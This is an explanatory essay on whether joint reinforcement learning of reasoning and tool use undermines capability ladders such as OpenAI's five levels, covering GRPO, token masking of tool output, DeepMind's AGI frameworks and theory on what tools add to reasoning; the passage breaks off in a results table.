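# Joint training of reasoning and tool use as evidence against separate stages of AI capability

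## Capability ladders and how models learn to reason with tools

A capability ladder ranks AI systems by level, on the idea that each level builds on the one below. Companies and researchers use such ladders to describe progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for software that can do most tasks at least as well as people. OpenAI's 2024 ladder places reasoning one level below agency, which here means the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by acting on an environment and responding to the results.

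Since 2025, many leading models have learned to reason and to use tools in the same reinforcement learning process, where a model makes attempts and their scores determine which ones the training encourages. If one process produces both abilities, it is no longer obvious that they are separate stages. Judging whether they are requires knowing what OpenAI claims with its ladder and how the training changes a model, token by token.

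### The five levels OpenAI showed its staff

OpenAI presented the ladder at an all-hands meeting in July 2024. Outsiders know it from press reports of an internal scheme. A company spokesperson described it to reporters for Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the short definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced:

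1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language.
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

Bloomberg gave more detail on the two levels relevant here. A level 2 reasoner can do basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate-level education who has no access to tools. A level 3 agent can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. The phrase about tools describes the person, and it is unclear whether the reasoner must also work without them. If it must, then level 2 is partly defined by lacking the tools that level 3 relies on.

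OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to reaching level 2. They had developed the levels with other senior leaders, considered them a work in progress, and planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board. None of these reports includes a test for deciding when a system has reached a level. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that AGI, the ladder's supposed endpoint, is not on it.

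That September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went through the same five levels in public and placed o1 on the second. OpenAI had released o1 two weeks earlier as a reasoning model, a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. McKay reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* that Altman said the step from level 1 to level 2 had taken a while but level 2 would lead quickly to level 3. This is the closest the reports come to claiming that systems that reason come first and make possible systems that act.

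The ladder that Google DeepMind researchers had proposed in November 2023 makes no such claim. Its rungs, which Goldman lists as "emerging," "competent," "expert," "virtuoso" and "superhuman," grade how well a system performs. If reasoning and acting turned out to grow together, that ladder would not have to change, but OpenAI's would need at least some revision.

### Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer

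A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. In ordinary training, the model processes existing text, and each adjustment to its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities) makes that text slightly more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of learning from existing text, and training adjusts the weights based on the attempts' scores.

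Suppose a model is given a mathematics problem with a known answer. It writes several attempts, which differ because its tokens are drawn at random, and some may reach the correct answer. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward, meaning a training signal that comes from checking an outcome, such as whether an answer is correct or whether code passes a test.

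A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem it is what anyone would expect, and on a very hard one it is worth learning from. So the next step turns each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the attempt did than a typical attempt at the same problem. Then comes the update, which changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one less so. The rule for the update is the policy gradient:

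$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the model receives with those weights. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. The task is $x$, the attempt is $T$ tokens long, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, and the "policy" is the model in its role of choosing tokens. $A$ is the advantage of the whole attempt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tasks and attempts.

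For each token, the rule finds the change to the weights that would have made that token more probable, multiplies the change by the advantage, and adds up the results. This assigns credit crudely, because every token in a successful attempt is weighted by the same advantage, including the tokens of a false start that the model later abandoned. Useful steps become more probable than the others only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the attempts that succeed.

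Training also requires an estimate of what a "typical attempt" scores. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict this score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the second network and compares attempts at the same problem with one another. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, gives the example of four attempts that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.5, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, also 0.5, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A success has a larger effect on training when successes are rarer. If only one of the four attempts had been correct, the mean would be 0.25, the success would get about +1.73 and each failure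 about −0.58.

If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore works only if the model already gets the task right some of the time. Verma learned this from a first run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

GRPO also discourages large changes to the model from any one batch of attempts. The model usually generates a large batch and is then updated on it several times, so by the last update its weights differ slightly from those that produced the text. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one and stops rewarding changes that move the ratio outside a set range, typically about 0.8 to 1.2.

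The model that made this method famous used text alone. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described two models. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model that had received no supervised training on worked solutions. It wrote 16 attempts at each question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. The content of the reasoning was not scored. Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, and checking earlier steps and trying alternatives became common, though no one had supplied examples of either.

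DeepSeek-R1 went through a longer sequence of supervised and reinforcement stages, but it had no tools either. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's finished code against test cases, but the results were used only for the reward and never added to the model's context. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model could not use search engines or calculators. They thought a training environment for tool use would not be hard to build and expected the next version to address the limitation, and DeepSeek's later training pipelines did include tools. If level 2 means solving problems without tools, R1 is about as pure an example of a level 2 reasoner as anyone has published.

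### What changes when the model can call a tool

A tool call is a span of model output that a program executes, such as a search query or a few lines of Python, and whose result returns to the model. Adding tool calls to the loop takes little machinery. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simplest versions. The instructions tell the model to reason first, put any search query between two special markers, and put its final answer between two others. When a program detects the marker that closes a query, it pauses generation, sends the query to a search engine, and pastes the results into the text between their own markers. The model then continues from there. If the model stops without producing a query or an answer, the program inserts a short first-person sentence saying that the action was wrong and needs rethinking. The loop ends when the model gives an answer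 or uses up its allowance of actions.

In an invented example, a model is asked how many years passed between the opening of the Eiffel Tower and that of the Empire State Building. The model first writes that it needs two dates, then writes a search query for the first. The search engine returns a passage that includes the year 1889. The model records the year, writes that the second date is still missing and sends another query, which returns a passage with 1931. It can then do the subtraction in its own text or write a line of Python, which the program runs, pasting in the result as it did the passages. The model answers 42. The full record of reasoning, calls and results is called a trajectory, and reinforcement learning on such trajectories is called agentic reinforcement learning.

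Adding search does not require changing the reward. Jin and colleagues rewarded only a final answer that exactly matched the reference answer, with no bonus for searching or for searching well. The policy gradient does not distinguish "reasoning" tokens from "action" tokens, so the advantage weights the tokens of a search query in the same way as those of the reasoning around it. Well-chosen queries and sound inferences both become more probable because attempts that contain them tend to end in a correct answer.

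Passages from the search engine are part of the trajectory, but they need different treatment because the policy gradient adjusts the model's choices, and the model did not choose their text. If the gradient were applied to every token, a correct answer would train the model to write the passage about the Eiffel Tower itself, when the useful habit was to search for it. A wrong answer would make an accurate passage less probable. Jin and colleagues therefore multiply each token's term by a mask, which is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the search engine returned. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, uses the same mask and explains that without it the model would learn to recite rows of the database. The model still reads the masked tokens and conditions its next steps on them, since the mask excludes them only from the update.

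In practice, the mask matters less than the theory might suggest. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports results on seven question-answering datasets for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with and without the mask. The average score was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it, and the scores were identical on two of the datasets. However, rewards during training fell substantially without the mask, so stability is as much a reason to use it as final accuracy.

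Models can still learn from the tool output that the mask excludes. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to work in a command line and added a second objective of predicting what the terminal will print after each command. This objective doesn't use the advantage. It rewards accurate prediction whether or not the attempt succeeded, so the model can learn from failed attempts too. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the share that an 8-billion-parameter model solved on a single try rose from 2.70 percent with ordinary GRPO to 5.17 percent with the added objective, and a 14-billion-parameter model's share rose from 5.17 to 10.79 percent. These scores are low, and the gain on this benchmark nearly vanished (7.64 to 7.87 percent) for a model that had already imitated some 15,000 expert demonstrations. The weight on the new objective also had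 to stay small. When Shrivastava and colleagues set it at four times their preferred value, training could collapse into useless commands whose output was easy to predict. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) applies a similar idea earlier, in the supervised training before reinforcement learning.

Tools bring back the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. A model that has never written a search query in the required format will get it wrong every time, so all its attempts earn the same reward. Verma's search agent began this way, writing malformed queries and earning a flat reward. Brief supervised training on a few hundred well-formed examples made some attempts succeed, and the agent started learning with no change to the reward function. Researchers call this short period of imitation a cold start. It gives a model the format and first habits it needs before reinforcement learning.

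### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

On April 16, 2025, three months after DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI released two reasoning models that could search the web, run Python, analyze files and generate images. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) said it had used reinforcement learning to teach both models how to use tools and to reason about when to use them. According to the OpenAI (2025) system card, the models call tools within their chain of thought. A model can crop an image or run code partway through its reasoning and continue from the result, as in the search example above but with more tools.

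In R1's training, a compiler graded the program after the model had finished. By contrast, o3 can run a program in the middle of an attempt, read the error message and try something else. Reinforcement learning can therefore make the model more or less likely to run code, as it can with the model's other choices.

In OpenAI's announcement, o4-mini scored 99.5 percent on the 2025 AIME on a single try with access to Python, and o3 scored 98.4. OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models that had no tools, since a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a few lines of code can solve some of the problems by trying every case. The difference between o4-mini's 99.5 percent and R1-Zero's 77.9 therefore shouldn't be credited to better reasoning, especially since the two scores come from different years' exams. The o4-mini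 score measures reasoning and tool use together, and the announcement offers no way to separate their contributions.

Newer models have since overtaken both, and OpenAI has retired them from ChatGPT. It removed o4-mini on February 13, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, which gave August 26 as the date for o3. Developers had longer to use the models through the API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini's shutdown there for October 23, and OpenAI lists December 11, 2026 as the last day for o3.

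The announcement is suggestive but thin evidence about the ladder. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini with reinforcement learning on both reasoning and tool use, but in the announcement it did not describe the mix of tasks with and without tools, the rewards, or the order of the tasks. It also did not say whether an earlier phase had trained reasoning alone, as one might guess because the company built o1 first.

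## The argument from joint training and what "separable" can mean

In *Training Agentic Reasoners* (Brown, 2025), a talk at a conference of engineers, Will Brown, a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect, came close to stating the argument against separate stages. He said people discuss reasoning and agents as two subjects when "they're kind of the same thing." He argued that an agent's working loop already has the parts of a reinforcement learning setup, so the kind of training that improved DeepSeek-R1's mathematics can improve an agent too. His example was o3, which he called "a very naturally agentic model."

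Earlier that year, Brown was still using OpenAI's sequence. Brown's February talk, *What RL Means for Agents* (2025), treats most agents as chains of model calls that developers assemble. One exception was deep research, an OpenAI product that browses the web and writes reports. Brown pointed out that OpenAI had trained it end to end on browsing and reasoning.

Brown wanted engineers to build better agents, and ranking AI systems was not his subject. Turned against capability ladders, his point becomes an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

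1. Ladders such as OpenAI's treat reasoning and agency as successive stages.
2. Many leading models now acquire both abilities in one reinforcement learning process.
3. Therefore, such ladders misdescribe how the two abilities arise.

The second premise is about joint training, which means updating one model on both reasoning and tool use. The model may practice both in the same trajectory, for example by searching for the Eiffel Tower's opening date in the middle of a calculation, or it may do mathematics without tools in some tasks and search the web in others, with both kinds of task updating the same weights. The argument is stronger for shared trajectories, because a single reward covers both the thinking and the searching.

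Even so, joint training doesn't show that reasoning and tool use can't be separate stages. One process can produce two distinct abilities. Piano lessons teach children both to read music and to move their fingers quickly, yet plenty of good pianists can't read music. One process can also produce abilities in order. Children learn to walk and run through much the same play, but they walk first. Similarly, within a single run of reinforcement learning, a model might have to become fairly good at reasoning before its tool calls earned any reward.

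So the argument also needs the premise that abilities which arise in one process are neither distinct nor ordered. That is false as a general rule. Anyone defending the conclusion must show something more specific about reasoning and agency, and what that is depends on what they mean by "inseparable".

### Four meanings of "separable"

Two abilities are separable in definition if people can say what each one is and tell them apart when they see them. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of research on agents that reason, do this with an equation. At step $t$ the model has a history $h_t$ of what it has observed, thought and done. It writes some reasoning $z_t$ and then takes an action $a_t$, such as a tool call or a final answer:

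$$\pi_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The probability of a thought and an action together is the probability of the thought multiplied by the probability of the action given that thought. This basic rule of probability holds for any model that thinks first and acts second, so it can't show that the two abilities are independent. But it does show that a model with one set of weights $\theta$ and one reward can still have two parts that an observer can name.

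Reasoning and action would be more separable in this sense if observers agreed about which steps of a trajectory are which, and less so if many steps were both. Some steps are hard to classify. A model that runs ten lines of Python to test a conjecture is both acting and reasoning. Reasoning without tools also has some of the structure of agency, since a model facing an unfamiliar problem tries an approach, notices that it fails and changes its plan, but it does so without feedback from outside the model. *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay by a member of the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, draws the boundary in about the same place. According to the essay, an agent has to decide when to stop thinking and act, cope with noisy or partial observations, and stay coherent over many tool calls, all of which a pure reasoning model can mostly avoid. This definition is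 workable, and the hard cases seem too few to overturn it.

If strong reasoning regularly appeared before strong agency, at several companies and within individual training runs, that would be evidence that the two are separable in order of arrival. Fewer grounds for separability would remain if both rose together from the start, or if some developers got agency first. Product history is weak evidence because it partly reflects what engineers chose to build. DeepSeek-R1 had no tools because DeepSeek had not yet built a training environment for them. The gap was also short. In *thinking searching and acting*, a September 2025 Interconnects essay, Nathan Lambert treats these three abilities as components of one kind of model and estimates that OpenAI needed only three to six months to combine them in o3.

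The abilities are separable in training if a developer can train one without changing the other. It would be good evidence of separability if training on mathematics without tools raised a model's mathematics scores but left its scores as an agent unchanged, and training on tool use did the reverse. A gain or loss in the untrained ability would be evidence against separability, since in both cases training aimed at one ability has changed the other. The equation above gives a reason to expect some effect on the untrained ability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the policy gradient has one term for the thought and another for the action, but both terms change the same $\theta$.

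Developers can design around this. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs* (2025) describes a model with new parameters for actions in an environment, which keeps those actions out of the model's input and separates them from reasoning in language. Training one part may still affect the other's performance, but the design suggests that joint training is a choice. The Qwen essay describes how its author's team made the opposite choice and tried to combine a mode that thinks at length with one that answers directly. Without careful data curation, the result was usually mediocre at both, and the team released separate versions later in 2025. Those two modes are not reasoning and agency, so the example is only an analogy, but it shows that behaviors in one model can interfere with each other.

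Finally, the abilities are separable in measurement if some models do well on tests of reasoning and badly on tests of agency, or the reverse. If every test put the models in nearly the same order, that would be evidence against separability. But it is hard to find tests that isolate either ability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give the example of testing a system's memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures how well it searches. They nevertheless recommend evaluating a system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a product works and its parts may be hard to separate. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it. Two models could differ on a test of agency because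 one company wrote better software for running its model.

Two abilities can be separable in one of these senses but not in another. Addition and subtraction are easy to define separately, but hardly anyone is good at one and hopeless at the other. Joint training is most relevant to separability in training, but even there it is indirect evidence, because laboratories that train the abilities together might have been able to train them apart.

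### When two abilities make two rungs

Two separable abilities form a ladder only if the lower one can exist without the higher one but the higher can't exist without the lower. Two questions are enough to test for this asymmetry.

| Can reasoning be strong while agency is weak? | Can agency be strong while reasoning is weak? | What the two abilities form |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Two rungs, with reasoning below agency |
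| No | Yes | Two rungs, with agency below reasoning |
| Yes | Yes | Two axes |
| No | No | One rung |

Psychologists who study brain injuries use a similar test, called double dissociation. If one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A, the psychologists doubt that either ability depends on the other.

The "two axes" row is the easiest to overlook. If each ability can be strong while the other is weak, the two are separable, but a ladder is still the wrong picture. Defending OpenAI's ladder by pointing to an excellent reasoner that makes a poor agent therefore answers only the question in the first column. DeepSeek-R1 may be such a case, though an advocate of the one-rung view can reply that R1 lacked practice with tools rather than ability, and that a brief cold start might have been enough to make it an agent. Experiments would have to test how much further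 training a model needs.

A capable agent that reasons poorly would be stronger evidence against the ladder. Not finding one is weaker evidence for it, because laboratories that train reasoning first, out of habit or convenience, would not produce such an agent even if one were possible.

"Strong" and "weak" are also matters of degree, so the choice of thresholds can create an order between the two abilities or reverse it. In the short definitions that Axios listed, agents are systems that can take actions. A program that fills in web forms would qualify without anything like doctorate-level problem solving, so on this reading agency comes first. In Bloomberg's fuller description, an agent works on a user's behalf for several days. A system is unlikely to manage that without solving some hard problems, so on this reading reasoning probably comes first. OpenAI published no test for either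 level, so both readings remain open.

### Manheim's objection to the order

David Manheim, who works on AI risk, criticized the order of OpenAI's five levels in 2024, soon after the press reported them. His main complaint was that calling them "levels" implies that OpenAI knew what each one required and that they would arrive in the listed order. He thought both unlikely. The five looked to him like distinct applications or outcomes that might appear in any order. He also objected to describing them as stages of "human-level" AI. He argued that a system that matched an unaided PhD holder would work much faster than any person and recall far more, so by some definitions it would already be superintelligent at level 2.

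Manheim's evidence came mostly from people. Many people who act competently on others' behalf could not solve problems at a doctorate level. Groups with no PhD holders run grocery stores, taxi companies and factories, which looks like level 5 without level 2. Developers were also already building AI agents meant to work for days without supervision, and Manheim saw no way to know whether OpenAI's next model would be an agent that fell short of the reasoning level or something else out of sequence. He suspected that the levels were mostly marketing.

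Manheim answers yes to the table's second question, but the human cases only partly support that answer. Someone who runs a grocery store without a doctorate still reasons well about suppliers, staff and a broken freezer. Her example shows that agency doesn't require *doctorate-level* reasoning, but it may still require a good deal of ordinary reasoning, so the objection wouldn't apply to a ladder with a lower threshold for its second rung. Manheim's point about implied knowledge is harder to answer, because OpenAI gave no public reason for expecting the order it chose.

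Others have since offered reasons. *Portable Reasoning*, a post from one of Amazon's AI laboratories, calls reasoning "the stability layer beneath agentic behavior." It argues that every click on a website changes what the agent faces next, so misreading one button can lead to total failure unless the agent can notice its mistake and adapt. Lambert, although he puts thinking, searching and acting in a single model, also says reasoning makes searching and acting far more useful. These are claims about how much reasoning helps, made by people who build such systems. They suggest that agents with poor reasoning don't get very far, which would give the ladder the asymmetry it needs, but neither source reports a comparison that tests this.

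### Levels as milestones

A defender of the ladder can also argue that joint training is irrelevant because the levels describe what products can do. On this view, how a company trained a model has no bearing on whether its product has reached a milestone.

This has good precedent. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, takes as its first principle that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes. Burnell and colleagues likewise aim to describe what a system accomplishes and take no position on the mechanism. If OpenAI's levels are milestones in this sense, then the first premise of the joint-training argument is true only in a weak form, and its conclusion about how abilities arise does not count against the levels.

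A list of milestones, though, gives no reason to expect that reaching one will help with the next. Yet Altman said of level 2 that "it enables level three relatively quickly," as quoted in Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). This claim that level 3 depends on level 2 could well be true, but someone who relies on it can't also say that the levels imply nothing about how one ability leads to another. The milestone reading also requires products to reach the levels in order. If a single release reached levels 2 and 3 together, both milestones would be real, but separating them would serve no purpose.

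### Frameworks that do not rank reasoning below agency

Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by grading systems on performance and generality instead. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each system is also classed as narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman and narrow. The language models of September 2023 were general but only "emerging", because they were competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other things, including mathematics. The framework doesn't require skills to develop in a particular order, though Morris and colleagues warn that the order could matter for safety, for example if a system became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

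They grade autonomy on a separate scale, from work that people do with no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy without determining it, because people may prefer to give a capable system little autonomy. Giving a lot of autonomy to a system that lacks capability, however, doesn't work well. Autonomy in this sense is how much of a task people hand over, so a model might be able to pursue a goal for days while its owner only asks it for advice. Because the scale concerns how people use a system, its link to overall capability is weak evidence about whether reasoning and agency are separate abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, counts the explicit treatment of autonomy as a strength, but notes that Google DeepMind has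 no set procedure for revising the levels.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the grid's generality scale has only two values. Their own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five, based on the range of tasks an agent masters.

More recent frameworks replace the level with a profile, a separate score for each of several abilities. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote "Levels of AGI", list ten faculties and would score a system on each by the share of a sample of adults that it outperforms. Reasoning is one of the ten, but agency is spread across several. Planning and keeping track of a goal belong to executive functions, correcting errors to metacognition, and tool use to generation, the faculty for producing outputs. Burnell and colleagues consider producing an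 output at least partly separate from deciding which output to produce. If they are right, the boundary between "reasoners" and "agents" separates two abilities that an agent uses together. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say that researchers still have to demonstrate such links.

A profile keeps the information that the asymmetry test requires, and a summary score can throw it away. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), start from the theory of human abilities behind most modern IQ tests and combine the results into an AGI score from 0 to 100 percent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) examines what happens to such a score when a system's abilities are uneven. The method is to vary the exponent $p$ in a generalized average of the $n$ ability scores $s_i$:

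$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Suppose one system scores 90 for reasoning and 10 for agency, and another scores 50 on both. With $p = 1$, the combined score is the ordinary average, so both get 50. With $p = -1$, the first gets 18 and the second still gets 50. A lower exponent penalizes imbalance more, but the combined score alone doesn't show which ability is weaker.

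A scheme can have both levels and a profile. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores reasoning and tool use as separate families of tests, takes a system's worst result in each family, and defines a level as a set of minimum scores, one per family. OpenAI's levels 2 and 3 would fit this scheme if level 2 required a high score for reasoning and set no minimum for tool use, and level 3 required high scores for both. The choice of minimums would then ensure that no system could reach level 3 without reaching level 2, however it was trained. An agent that used tools well but reasoned badly would reach neither level, and only its profile would show its skill with tools.

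## Theory: what tools add to reasoning, and whether acting is a different learning problem

### Text-only reasoning as the case with no tools

In mathematical terms, a model that reasons in text alone is an agent with an empty set of tools. The formula for the probability of a trajectory makes this visible. At turn $t$ the model writes a stretch of text $a_t$, which may contain reasoning, a tool call or both, and the environment returns a result $e_t$. If $x$ is the task, $h_t$ is everything written or returned before turn $t$, and $T$ is now the number of turns, then

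$$P_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t)\cdot \mathcal{E}(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The factor $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model writes $a_t$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the probability that the environment responds with $e_t$. *Seg-ReSearch* (2026), which trains a model to mark out objects in videos with the help of web searches, uses a similar factorization and treats the environment's part as a constant. The model's weights $\theta$ don't affect how a search engine responds to a given query, so the environment's terms drop out of the policy gradient and only the terms for the model's own text remain. This is the theoretical justification for the mask that Jin and colleagues put over search results.

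Without tools, the environment returns nothing, so there is only one turn and the product reduces to $\pi_\theta(a_1 \mid x)$. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero essentially by maximizing the expected reward under that distribution.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same relation in terms of decision processes. In the text-only case, there is one state (the prompt) and one action (the whole response), and then the episode ends. In the agentic case, the state keeps changing, the model sees only part of it, and the possible actions include tool calls as well as text. The paper calls the text-only case "degenerate", a mathematical term for a special case that lacks most of the general structure, and describes the move away from it as a paradigm shift.

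The same formal fact can therefore support treating reasoning and acting as one learning problem or as two. A mate-in-one puzzle is a special case of chess, but a beginner who can solve one may be unable to plan a game. The puzzle is also a sensible thing to learn first, so a defender of OpenAI's ladder could accept the mathematics and still keep reasoning and acting as separate stages. The special-case argument does rule out the idea that agents need a different kind of training objective.

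### Thinking as one of the available actions

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) put thinking and acting into one model and ask when training would produce any thinking. At each step, their agent chooses either an environment action, which can change the world and earn a reward, or a thought action, which changes only the agent's "thought state".

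They prove that an optimal agent never thinks. Thoughts bring no reward themselves, and they delay the reward, which is worth less the later it comes. Thinking helps only while the agent is imperfect, and only if a thought switches it to a better way of acting that it already has. In their example, an agent stands in a corridor of ten squares with a goal at the right-hand end. At first, it walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch to the second thought state and then walk. After ten rounds, it walks toward the goal from every square without thinking first.

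In the model, agency can be strong while reasoning is weak, and reasoning is valuable only for the actions it improves (giving a final answer counts as an action). "Thinking" here means explicit steps of thought, not the computation inside a network. But the model has only ten squares, so an agent can learn the best move for each one, which is impossible for every situation on the web. The result shows that the ladder's order isn't a logical necessity, but it is only weak evidence about the agents that companies build.

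### What a tool puts within reach

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, ask what a tool adds to a model that can already reason. Their argument uses the model's support, which is the set of all texts it has some chance of producing for a given prompt. Its empirical support is the smaller set of texts it produces with probability at least $\varepsilon$, a threshold for what one could hope to see in practice.

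They begin with an earlier theorem, which they credit to Wu and colleagues, that reinforcement learning on text can't take a model outside the support of its base model. With $q$ for the base model and $\pi_\theta$ for the trained one,

$$\text{supp}(\pi_\theta) \subseteq \text{supp}(q)$$

A model learns from its own attempts, so training cannot reward a text that the model has zero probability of producing.

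The theorem has little force for real language models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash?* that the last step of the network normally gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text is already in the support. The important quantity is how often correct answers appear, which they measured by giving base and trained models up to thousands of attempts at each question. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once. Training still made the model far more reliable. On one set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, an earlier version answered 96 percent correctly in one attempt, compared with 12 percent for the base model, though both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts.

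*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes the same trade-off between reliability and coverage in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It proves, under one assumption, that concentrating probability raises single-attempt accuracy only by lowering the chance of success on some prompts. Text-only training is limited in the looser sense that it mostly makes existing successes more frequent.

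Lin and Xu then prove that a tool can enlarge the empirical support. Suppose a problem requires the output of a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a random string of $m$ bits for each new input and the same string whenever the input is repeated. A model with access to the box calls it and copies down the result. A model without access has to guess, and each guess is right with probability $2^{-m}$. For a correct trajectory $y^*$ that contains the string, the two probabilities are therefore related by

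$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x)\cdot 2^{-m}$$

With 256 bits, the model without the tool produces the trajectory with probability $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$, which is too low to expect it in any feasible number of samples. If the model with the tool produces it half the time, any sensible threshold $\varepsilon$ lies between the two probabilities, so the trajectory is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the model without it.

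The theorem also states that adding a tool removes no solutions, but the proof has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that a model with a tool can always decline to use it, so it can still write whatever the text-only model can. This holds for exact support but can fail for empirical support, because a model that calls its tool nine times in ten has less probability left for solutions in plain text. A text solution that used to appear in 2 percent of attempts might now appear in 0.2 percent, below a threshold of 1 percent. The gap doesn't affect the main point that some solutions can be reached only with a tool.

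The oracle is also an idealization. Lin and Xu compare it to SHA-256, a standard function for computing digital fingerprints, but SHA-256 is a published algorithm that a model could work through in writing without guessing. The obstacle in practice is the length of the text, since the computation takes more than a thousand operations on 32-bit numbers.

### Checking ten million cases

Lin and Xu's second theorem concerns length. They count two trajectories as the same strategy if both carry out the same core algorithm, and call a strategy feasible under a budget of $B$ tokens if the model can write at least one version of it that fits. The budget covers the prompt, the model's text and everything the tools return.

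Suppose a problem requires testing every whole number up to ten million. A model working in prose has to write something for each number, which takes 100 million tokens even at ten tokens each. The models in Lin and Xu's experiments had 16,384 tokens for a response, enough for about 1,600 numbers. A Python loop that runs the same test takes a few dozen tokens, and its length is almost the same for ten numbers as for ten billion. Similarly, solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns involves a table of coefficients that alone has a million entries, but a program can pass that table to a numerical library in one line.

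The theorem generalizes from such examples to show that, for any token budget, some problems are large enough that a strategy fits within the budget as code but not as prose. This is convincing for any one strategy, but a problem may have more than one. A model that adds up the whole numbers to ten million one at a time in prose would run out of tokens, while a model that knows the formula $n(n+1)/2$ would need only a few. The token count also leaves out the computer's running time. A loop over ten million cases finishes quickly, but a loop over $2^{256}$ cases, though just as short to write, would never finish.

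### Lin and Xu's experiments

To see whether the theory matters in practice, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems with access to a Python interpreter. They compared it with Qwen3-8B without tools on two years of the AIME and on Omni-MATH-512, which contains 512 very hard competition problems whose answers a program can check. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts.

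| Benchmark | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 256 attempts | Text only, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
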